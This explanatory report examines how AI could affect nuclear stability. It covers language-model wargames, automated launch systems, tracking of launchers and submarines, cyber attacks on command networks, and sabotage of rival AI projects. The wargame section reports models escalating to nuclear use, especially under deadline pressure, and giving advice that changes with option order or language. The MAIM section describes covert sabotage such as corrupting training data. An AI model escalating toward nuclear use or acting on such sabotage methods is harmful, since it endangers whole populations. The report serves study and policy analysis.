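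*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which copies of one language model played eight fictional nations over fourteen turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team ran ten games for each of five models in each of three scenarios. No model showed a statistically significant de-escalation during the games, and escalation often came in sudden jumps. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2 per cent of its actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training in about 7 per cent. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates are out of date, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that training can make a large difference.

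Newer models do not reliably escalate less. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. The two sides moved simultaneously. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Across 21 games and 329 turns, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

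Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times in Payne's simulation, but only once by deliberate choice, when Gemini selected it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, once a final nuclear warning and once an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes, and a rule that simulates accidents escalated it to full strategic war. The rule gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than the player intended. Real forces also have accidents, and a plan for a "limited" nuclear strike would have to keep the strike limited despite them.

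Time pressure coincided with the largest change in behaviour. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight matches. Payne suspects that training had taught the model restraint that held only until defeat looked certain. He also acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios containing them, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference. Either way, a tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have judged GPT-5.2 to be a cautious adviser.

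The game's rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that escalated was often just playing well. Payne had only 21 games to analyze, and newer versions have since replaced the models, as he expected.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice on separate scenarios. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company with a commercial interest in the subject because it has worked on language-model decision systems for the US government. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the countries and wording in these scenarios produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios,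 the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini advised against any escalation most often, in 58 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent.

Such averages hide a lot of inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and all five replies agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A planner who asks once may get advice that the same system would contradict if asked again. Seven of the eight models also recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect a prejudice or a sensible reading of North Korea's position, and the experiment can't distinguish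 the two.

The language in which a model reasons can change whether it chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a board-game crisis in which their side was the only one with nuclear weapons and launching always won. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the figure from 40 to 93 per cent. Replacing "English" with "Japanese" in that instruction, with the rest of the prompt still in English, lowered it to 37 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. The game has no retaliation, so the results reveal little about deterrence, but an adviser's recommendation should not depend this much on a change of wording that a general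 would consider trivial.

Nuclear weapons appeared in nearly all of Payne's games, while no model in Jensen's study recommended using them in more than 2 per cent of its answers. The figures are not directly comparable, because a game of many turns gives a player many chances to fire while a single question gives only one, and the two studies did not test the same set of models. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat any of these numbers as the probability that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war.

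Simulated play is good for finding a system's faults before anyone buys it. A model that reverses its decision when someone reorders the options is unreliable, and a ministry can discover this without a realistic crisis. Simulated play is less suited to predicting how states will behave, because a language model doesn't risk losing a city or have to persuade a cabinet, and it may be imitating the books it learned from. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars write more about how countries escalate than about how they stop, which could bias the models towards escalation, though nobody has tested this. None of these experiments included a human decision-maker. Researchers would learn more about the actual danger by running exercises in which experienced officers receive good and bad advice from a model, and recording when they follow it.

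### The leader's decision and the clock

AI could give a leader more time to decide. If officers need ten minutes to confirm and assess a warning, and software cuts this to four, the leader gains six minutes to telephone the other capital or wait for data from another radar. But governments may not use the time that way. A military that can act faster may shorten its procedures, and its rival may feel it has to do the same. Both leaders could end up with no more time than before, and with less understanding of what their computers are doing.

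The second RAND Europe study, *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), examines this problem in non-nuclear command and control (C2), the processes through which commanders direct their forces. It found that AI and better sensors can speed up operations and support decisions, and that resilient, distributed command networks can strengthen deterrence. But it judged that current trends were, on balance, potentially destabilising. Opaque automation, pressure for speed, and dependence on commercial satellites and cloud services that the armed forces don't control could outweigh the benefits. Jamming, cyber attacks and strikes on important nodes are relatively accessible to attackers and can be hard to attribute.

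The study deals with conventional forces, but a nuclear crisis would probably begin with them, and some of the same satellites and communications links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A state that fears losing control because its command network might not survive an attack has more reason to strike first. RAND also expects democracies and more centralised governments to misread each other. Democracies often favour distributed authority and human oversight, while more centralised governments may put more value on tightly controlled, automated decision chains. Each could mistake the other's normal procedure for preparation to attack.

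Automated systems on opposing sides can also react to each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems helped wipe out a huge amount of stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike on a city could not be undone.

### The order: Perimeter and automated threats

The Soviet Union automated part of the last step, the launch order, during the Cold War. Its system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, may still be active in some form. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, if it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system passed launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker,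 who still had to decide whether to launch.

Perimeter was meant to be stabilising, because leaders who expect retaliation even if they are killed have less need to fire on the first warning. This is the main argument for building such systems. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made it in 2019 when they proposed an American version, arguing that new weapons leave too little time to respond. Perimeter also had to detect explosions, which are much better evidence of an attack than a satellite's report of a launch, and its sensors measured different physical effects. But a nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb could set off the same sensors, and if communications failed in the confusion, the officer in the bunker would have little other information.

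A government could also automate launch in order to frighten others. A threat of nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. A computer would carry it out anyway, unless someone programmed it to take the consequences into account. A leader who hands the decision to a machine makes the threat more believable by giving up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

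Schwartz and Horowitz tested this reasoning in three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his troops with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack.

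| Respondents | Date | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons, automated threat compared with human one | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 British citizens | September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Significantly lower |
| About 1,060 British citizens | February 2024 | Significantly higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| 117 Members of Parliament | October 2024 | No difference (about 39% for both) | About 9 points lower |

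The second experiment's result may have been weaker because its wording was milder and did not say that a computer would make the final decision. Oddly, automation made the MPs less willing to defy Russia but no more convinced that Russia would fire. Schwartz and Horowitz speculate that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or thought that a retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

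Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects "meaningful but modest". The scenario in the experiments also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, so they did not have to consider the hardest question a real government would face, which is whether Putin was bluffing. Russia would be very unlikely to share the source code to prove that he wasn't, and a state that could gain from an automated threat without running the risk would have a strong incentive to lie about it.

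The risk would be considerable because, with no human check, every false alarm would lead to a launch. With one check a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the figures used earlier, a month-long crisis would carry about a 3 per cent chance of nuclear use by mistake. The public in the first experiment seemed to understand this, and put the chance of an accident more than 13 points higher when the system was automated. The MPs saw no significant difference, which is more worrying because politicians would have to approve such a system.

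### How AI could steady a decision

The strongest argument for using AI in nuclear warning is that it could reduce false alarms. In the worked example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent raises the chance that a single alarm is real from about 1 to 9 per cent. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent hardly changes that chance. The most useful program might therefore look for innocent explanations, such as sunlight on clouds or a scheduled rocket test, and quickly report any it finds to the officer. AI could also search a state's own command network for weaknesses before an enemy finds them.

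These benefits depend on how governments build and use the software. The sensors need separate models, trained on different data, and officers need to see when the models disagree. Testers have to measure the false-alarm rate under realistic conditions and with someone trying to fool the system. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a false alarm, and simulated trials count only to the extent that the simulation is realistic. RAND recommends that personnel practise questioning the software's output and working without it when systems fail.

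The minutes saved must also reach the leader, who can safely use them to deliberate only if the state's missiles would survive an attack. Otherwise, even an excellent warning system may only prompt the leader to fire sooner. Rivals may still object to better sensors, since some sensors that detect launches could also help to find the launchers.

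## Whether AI could remove a state's ability to retaliate

In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, listed three ways a state could lose its second-strike capability. An attacker could destroy all the state's nuclear weapons in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or shoot down whatever it fires back. Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think AI could help with each of these but doubt that it will end deterrence between the major nuclear powers. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough AI lead could end it. Even if nobody attacks, a state that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to build more weapons, raise its alert level or sabotage its rival's AI programme.

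### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which are easy to destroy but hard to find. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, examine the sensors that might find them. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together about 30 per cent of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran used a year of weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

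Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large ones would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could image a given area 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Reaching 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million, but each scans only about a hundredth as much ground as the large design. Matching one large satellite's coverage would therefore take a hundred of them, at $0.5–1 billion, so the saving is smaller than the unit price suggests. Even so, Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radars could provide persistent surveillance of the Earth's surface. Groups of satellites can also locate a radio transmitter by triangulation.

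AI would process the sensor data, which is already more than human analysts can examine. Engineers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on labelled images of launchers and ordinary vehicles until it can tell them apart in new images. China's military parades in Beijing provide images of its launchers for this training. Other software can match a radar detection to a radio signal, and use a launcher's speed and the road map to work out where it could have gone.

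That last step matters because the search area grows quickly. A launcher driving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 5 km after ten minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 2,830 square kilometres. An attacker that has lost sight of the launcher could bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, as most unclassified studies assume, according to Winter-Levy. If each warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, the minimum number needed is the search area divided by the area one warhead covers.

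| Time from last sighting to explosion | Area to cover (sq km) | Warheads per launcher | Warheads for 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 79 | 3 | 300 |
| 14 minutes | 154 | 6 | 600 |
| 30 minutes | 707 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 60 minutes | 2,827 | 100 | 10,000 |

The United States has 1,770 deployed warheads, so in this example it could cover 100 launchers after ten minutes but not after thirty. These numbers are rough because blast circles have to overlap, which raises the number of warheads needed, and rivers and mountains keep trucks out of much of the area, which lowers it.

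AI can shorten only part of the delay between detecting a mobile launcher and hitting it. It might recognise the launcher in seconds, but a missile from another continent still takes about thirty minutes to arrive, and the launcher can keep moving during that time. An attacker would have to fire from much closer, or track the launcher while the missile travels and redirect the warhead in flight.

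### The odds of destroying everything

Suppose the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. That leaves a chance of about 63 per cent that at least one survives, and one missile can destroy a city. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each.

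The outcomes of strikes on different launchers may not be independent, though. If the attacker's errors all come from one flaw in its tracking software, the same 99 per cent average could mean a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 1 per cent chance that they all survive. Those odds might tempt a reckless leader, but no one could confirm them in advance, because nobody can rehearse an attack on a rival's entire nuclear force. Lalwani doubts that an American president would simply trust an AI system's report of where all of China's weapons were.

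A leader who is convinced that war is coming may find even an imperfect first strike attractive, because facing one missile in retaliation is better than facing 100 in an attack. Better tracking can therefore weaken crisis stability long before it makes possible a "splendid" first strike, one that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate.

### Decoys, jamming and dispersal

Tracking software has the same problem with false alarms as a warning system, because launchers are rare and trucks are common. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that software which mistook 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies roughly a million similar vehicles per launcher. At that rate, an attacker looking for 100 launchers would also find about 10,000 false targets, far more than it could bomb.

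The defender can cheaply make its mobile launchers harder to find. It can build decoys, hang netting over roads, hide launchers in tunnels, move them under cloud and disguise them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile to be carried in a vehicle that looked just like an ordinary lorry. Analysts could not have told it apart from hundreds of thousands of real lorries, even with the sharpest satellite images. Jammers and radar-absorbing materials interfere with radar. To avoid radio interception, crews can use land lines or very short transmissions, and generative AI could help produce hundreds of convincing fake signals for each real transmitter. Driving faster also helps, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the search area.

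Software can also fail without anyone trying to fool it. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force program that had learned to recognise a missile viewed at an oblique angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent success. The test took place by 2021, and image recognition has improved since, so the 25 per cent figure is weak evidence of how current software would perform. An attacker would still have difficulty knowing when its software was wrong, because a defender can keep its best disguises hidden until a war. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot missile defence system needed eleven software modifications to cope with Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight. A state launching a disarming nuclear strike would have no time to make such changes.

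Analysts disagree about whether mobile missiles are becoming easier to find and destroy. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argues that new technology is making the United States and others better able to attack nuclear forces even when they move. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin concluded that China's mobile missiles were not guaranteed to survive a nuclear attack, given the size of the American arsenal, but he questioned whether a proposed American space radar could track them persistently. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023) argues that existing studies greatly underestimate the difficulty because they assume the defender will operate its launchers badly. This criticism seems fair, since a state that depended on its mobile launchers for survival would presumably change how it operated them once it learned what satellites could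 detect.

Dispersal protects launchers only once they have left their bases. An attacker that detects preparations to move them may strike before they scatter. Even sensors too poor to follow launchers on the road could create this incentive. The defender can remove it only by keeping some launchers permanently dispersed or by moving them early in a crisis, when the move may look like preparation for war.

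### Submarines and "transparent oceans"

Missile submarines are harder to find than trucks. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly rely on sound. They either listen for a submarine's noise (passive sonar) or send out pulses and listen for echoes (active sonar). Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. Detecting a submarine once is also of little use unless the hunter can keep tracking it. A day after being detected, a submarine travelling at 5 knots could be anywhere in about 155,000 square kilometres of sea, an area larger than England.

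The "transparent oceans" debate is about whether AI and cheap sensors will change this. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, describes how AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are eroding submarines' stealth. Pimpale proposes using radar satellites to look for the wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and satellites carrying lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, to search the upper 200 metres of the sea in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the satellites found.

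Radar satellites would have difficulty detecting submarines from the waves they raise at the surface. Fetter and Sankaran report that even a fast, shallow submarine raises waves of only 0.1 to 0.2 metres. A radar satellite might detect these in its sharpest mode, but that mode covers too little sea to be useful unless the operator already knows where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable surface waves. A missile submarine can therefore avoid this method by staying deep and moving slowly, as it normally does. Lidar may be a better prospect, but clouds would leave gaps in its coverage, and a submarine below 200 metres would be out of range.

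Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies and found that only one, using AI to process passive sonar signals, can improve detection. He judges the improvement incremental and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Faint signals, background noise and deliberate deception limit what any algorithm can extract, as Stefanick (2025) also argues in *Undersea nuclear forces*. For example, a defender can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and the software then has to distinguish the real submarine from the recording.

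Stefanick also argues that the same sensors will probably protect submarines more than they threaten them. China and Russia keep their missile submarines in defended waters near home, known as bastions, where they can install and repair sensors much more easily than a distant enemy can. These sensors would detect American attack submarines that come to hunt there. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send, with about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 across the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985. American missile submarines instead hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean.

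General claims about submarines can mislead, because their survivability has always depended on whose submarines they are and who is looking for them (Cote 2019). Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. China now has its own programme, called Transparent Oceans. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) discussed it mainly as a threat to American attack submarines, which matter for a war over Taiwan. He called his conclusions tentative because little information is public.

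If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, at least one escapes about 40 per cent of the time, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Lieutenant General John Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that an adversary's ability to locate submerged missile submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Suspecting that a rival had this capability might also weaken that confidence, even if the rival did not have it.

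### What a large AI lead might buy

Pimpale's main argument is that nuclear deterrence has survived because destroying or intercepting a missile costs far more than building another one, not because doing so is physically impossible. He gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A state with a large AI lead could then afford vast satellite constellations and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old prices for new missiles and submarines.

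Pimpale's example depends on a larger saving than he forecasts. A tenfold reduction would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Interceptors become much cheaper than the missile only at the $100,000 he uses next, which is a hundredfold reduction. Even a tenfold reduction looks optimistic. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examined, production made up 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and administration made up the rest. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale replies that much of production is also office work, and that military projects carry extra costs for paperwork and security-cleared staff. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the saving would be tenfold.

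A rival would also have time to respond, since nobody can hide thousands of satellites. Most countermeasures are fairly cheap. Adding decoys to a missile, for example, costs less than adding interceptors to a shield. A state that could no longer rely on missiles might use other means, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions coastal torpedoes, stealth bombers and weapons smuggled into the target country in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles.

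The case for durable deterrence is weaker if AI advances very suddenly, because it depends on rivals having years to adapt. Lalwani concedes that a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, could change the assessment. The need to build factories, rockets and ships would still slow the leader down, but nobody knows by how much.

### Cyber attack on nuclear command

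An attacker that can't find every weapon might try to block the order to use them. Hackers have already disabled some military systems. In 2007, Israel reportedly hacked Syria's air defences while its aircraft destroyed an unfinished nuclear reactor. Just before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia disabled ViaSat satellite modems to disrupt Ukrainian command, but Ukraine's forces still defended effectively. More than 100 cyber attacks on satellite infrastructure followed in that war, none as sophisticated, according to Fetter and Sankaran. They suggest that such weapons may work only once, against a victim that does not expect them.

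Nuclear systems have also had flaws. In the 1990s, the Pentagon found an electronic back door through which an intruder could have sent launch orders to American missile submarines. It has since found serious vulnerabilities in newer weapons, including the next generation of missile submarines and land-based missiles.

AI makes it easier to look for such flaws. Pimpale cites Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as evidence that AI can discover software vulnerabilities. He doubts that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but thinks intruders might confuse or delay it, or make its owners trust it less. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair the flaws first. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more, but the answer probably depends on how quickly a military can update its equipment.

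Developers and government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, measure AI models' hacking ability on practice networks called cyber ranges. A high score shows that a model can carry out many of the steps of an attack, but not that it could reach a nuclear command system. On a range, the model often starts inside the network and can try again after a failure. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of three has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An intruder in a nuclear network may get only one attempt, because a failure could alert the defenders or look like the start of a war.

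An attacker also has to get into the network. Governments can make this harder by isolating their most sensitive networks from the internet, and some nuclear equipment may hardly use digital technology at all. Isolation can fail, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's isolated enrichment plant at Natanz showed in 2010. But getting into an isolated network usually takes an insider or tampered equipment, and years of intelligence work, which a better hacking program cannot replace by itself. The attacker also cannot test its malware on the real target, so it has to build a model of the network, and the model's accuracy depends on what its spies have learned.

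Even a successful intrusion might not stop retaliation. The American nuclear command, control and communications network has more than 150 systems, which do not all use the same software or radio frequencies. If a state has five independent ways of sending a launch order, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one still works. British submarines also carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Winter-Levy thinks a cyber attack would be more useful for delaying a response while the attacker searched for launchers and submarines. Such an attack is therefore more dangerous when combined with better tracking.

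Fetter and Sankaran conclude that cyber weapons are unlikely to add much to the incentive for a preventive nuclear strike, because an attacker can't reliably test them. A state that had already decided to strike might use them anyway, since it would have little to lose if they failed.

A government can fear intrusion even if no rival has a working weapon. If it mistakes espionage in its command network for the first stage of an attack, it could respond by giving commanders advance authority to fire, or by planning to launch on warning. Either step protects its ability to retaliate if an attack is under way, but makes an accidental war more likely if it isn't. A rival could also exploit the fear, for example by switching off one part of the government's missile defence system during a crisis and claiming that it could do the same to the nuclear forces. The government would have no quick way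 to find out whether the claim was a bluff.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States may also act on what they expect AI to do later. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let a rival become the only owner of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The owner might use it to find submarines and mobile launchers or to build a working missile shield, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Because the leading state could not credibly promise not to use its advantage (the commitment problem described earlier), rivals would have reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

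Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Any state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect them to sabotage the attempt, so it has less reason to try. They describe a ladder of possible actions:

1. Spying on the developers and their facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
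3. Open cyber attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

They believe this standoff already exists by default, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as building it normally and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences.

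#### What a rival can see

MAIM can work only if states know what their rivals are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's AI projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Satellite images can show a data centre and its power supply, but not whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous new model. A better algorithm may also advance a project without new construction. States could therefore miss a real threat or attack a harmless commercial service.

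Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies is easy, requiring little more than an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program. They add that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections without revealing commercial secrets, though they call this idea speculative. Spying may not stay easy, because companies that learn how exposed they are will improve their security.

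Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough for covert sabotage to pass as an ordinary malfunction. That helps the saboteur avoid retaliation, but a state that doesn't know it has been attacked won't be deterred from trying again, so undetected sabotage delays a project without doing much to discourage it. A state might also blame a rival for a genuine malfunction.

#### Where the red line lies

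Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, since a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. MAIM's trigger is a "destabilizing" AI project, a term states may interpret differently. The clearest candidate in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research entirely on their own, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. In practice, a company may hand over the work gradually, with no obvious point at which AI begins doing all of it.

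Pimpale argues that sabotage works only if it comes early, because once the lead is large enough, the leader has already trained the systems that matter. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of a trained model stored elsewhere. A cautious state would therefore want to act early, when it has the least evidence that the project is dangerous. A later red line would be easier to justify, but by then sabotage might no longer work.

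#### Whether sabotage would stay limited

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to act before a rival achieves AI dominance, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in mutual assured destruction. A state that believes its rival is close to success therefore has to act or give up on stopping it. In this respect, MAIM resembles preventive war more than nuclear retaliation.

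The risk depends on which kinds of sabotage are available. Suppose a state considers a rival's dominance and a war equally bad. If covert sabotage always worked and carried a 2 per cent risk of war, the state would gain by using it once the rival's chance of success exceeded 2 per cent. If the only option were a missile strike on the data centre, equally effective but with a 40 per cent risk of war, the state would hold back until the rival's chance of success exceeded 40 per cent. It would then have to choose between a probable defeat and a serious risk of war.

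*Against racing to AGI* (2025) broadly favours deterrence over a race because mutual deterrence slows both sides down. But it warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Better security at AI companies, which most governments want for other reasons, could therefore make mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks probably unnecessary, but that judgement depends on hacking and other sabotage continuing to work.

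Past cases offer limited reassurance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists sabotage of the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built an arsenal despite the sabotage. None of them was a nuclear-armed great power defending the industry it considered most important. In the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it.

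Hendrycks and colleagues defend MAIM partly by comparing it with the alternatives. They argue that a voluntary halt would fail without verification, and that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would provoke the attacks it was meant to make irrelevant. They also regard the standoff as temporary, and think states would have an incentive to accept inspections while it lasts. This is a good argument for discussing red lines before a crisis, which the new US-China dialogue on advanced AI could do, but it is less persuasive as evidence that the threats would still deter states if the talks failed.

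#### If nuclear deterrence survives

The incentive to sabotage also depends on whether an AI lead would be decisive. Winter-Levy argues that nuclear weapons limit what even a much stronger state can demand. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia on matters that Russia considers vital. If China or Russia could still retaliate against a United States with superintelligent AI, falling behind in AI would be harmful but survivable. In the example above, reducing the harm from a rival's dominance from 100 to 20 raises the threshold for covert sabotage from 2 to 10 per cent. A missile strike would never be worthwhile, because its expected harm is 40.

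Secure retaliatory forces therefore make a war over AI less likely, and on present evidence Russia, China and the United States can keep theirs for at least the next decade or two. States with few launchers and noisy submarines have a smaller margin of safety. But a government that doubts its deterrent may act before it has proof that the deterrent is vulnerable. Pimpale expects states that fall behind to build more weapons, rely more on launch on warning and threaten one another's satellites and chip factories, possibly years before anyone could carry out a disarming strike.

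## Neurotechnology: from soldier performance to strategic effect

Neurotechnology can affect strategic stability only through its effects on people. A drone pilot might react faster, a warning officer might stay alert longer, or a leader might fall ill during a crisis. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes military uses as being at a very early stage, with much of the research still in laboratories in a few countries. There is no public evidence that neurotechnology has yet changed a state's incentive to strike first or to arm.

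### How the devices work

Neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses and chemicals. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up the electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode registers the combined activity of a huge number of neurons after the skull has weakened and blurred it, and clenching the jaw can drown out the signal. Surgeons can get a sharper record by placing a sheet of electrodes on the brain's surface, and electrodes that penetrate the tissue can pick out single neurons.

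Optical devices shine near-infrared light through the scalp and measure how much of it the blood absorbs. The absorption changes when active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, but this takes several seconds, which is too slow for steering a vehicle. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the same blood response in finer detail and throughout the brain, but its scanner weighs several tonnes.

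Other devices alter brain activity. The simplest passes a weak current, usually one or two milliamps, between electrodes on the scalp, which makes the neurons underneath slightly more or less likely to fire. Magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the head. The coil's rapidly changing field induces a current in the brain tissue below, strong enough to make a thumb twitch. Focused ultrasound can reach deeper and act on a spot a few millimetres across, though researchers are still working out how it affects neurons.

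Better signals generally require surgery, which can cause bleeding and infection. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025*, a summary of a one-day conference in Geneva, notes that an implant can later move inside the body and that its maker can go out of business. When the company behind the Second Sight visual prosthesis failed, users faced a risk of infection and some lost vision. One firm avoids open brain surgery by threading electrodes through a blood vessel, as doctors do with a stent, but these electrodes sit further from the neurons. A paralysed patient may accept the risks of an implant to communicate again, but a healthy pilot has much less reason to.

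### How much a brain signal can carry

Engineers often rate a brain-computer interface (BCI) by how much information it transmits. Suppose a user picks from N equally likely options, the device identifies the choice correctly with probability P, and its errors fall evenly on the other options. The information in each selection, in bits, is then:

B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

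The first term is what a perfect device would transmit, and the other two reduce that amount to account for mistakes. With four options and 90 per cent accuracy, the terms are 2, −0.14 and −0.49, so each selection carries about 1.37 bits. At 20 selections a minute, the user sends about 27 bits a minute.

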